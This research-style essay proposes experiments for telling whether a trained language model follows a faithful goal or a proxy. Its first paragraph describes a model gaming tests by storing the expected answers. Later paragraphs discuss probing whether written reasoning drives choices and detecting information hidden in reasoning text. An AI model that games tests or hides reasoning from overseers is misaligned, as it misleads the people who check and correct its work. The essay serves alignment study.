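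Suppose training rewarded a model for writing programs that passed a set of tests. The faithful criterion is that the program works, and a likely proxy is that it passes the visible tests. A user asks for a program that handles every input and supplies three tests. On ordinary problems, both criteria usually favor the same program, so a better experiment would use a problem that is hard to solve in general but whose tests are easy to pass by storing the three expected answers. A model with the faithful criterion should keep trying or admit that it failed, while a model with the proxy should store the answers.

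Comparing short and long reasoning limits would make this experiment more informative. If the proxy guides the model's search, extra time should help it find less obvious ways of passing the tests without solving the problem. If storing the answers is only a habit from training, the model should do it about as often with a short limit as with a long one, and only on problems that resemble its training problems. Higher accuracy with more time would not be enough to show that the model is searching, since a long calculation also needs many steps even when the model never compares options.

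A model's written reasoning might state a criterion, such as "I need the solution with the fewest steps". Researchers can test whether the criterion affects the model's choice by replacing "fewest steps" with "least memory" partway through the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model then rejects the option it was about to choose, the written criterion influences the choice. If it makes the same choice and adjusts its explanation, something other than the written criterion probably determines the choice.

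An edit like this tests only what people can read in the text. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* suggests that a search might form across many passes by hiding information in the words the model writes. The essay considers this difficult to learn in ordinary text prediction, but notes that scratchpads exist to carry information from one pass to the next. Researchers could check for hidden information by paraphrasing the reasoning. If the model's choices change even though the meaning doesn't, the original wording carried information beyond its meaning.

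A commenter on the same essay describes a comparison that could isolate the effect of amortization. In *rejection sampling*, a program uses a reward model to choose among a language model's answers, much as V-STaR uses its verifier. Reinforcement learning can use the same reward model to train the language model to write high-scoring answers directly. Researchers know which criterion the trained model learned from, so they could look for situations where it competently pursues something else.
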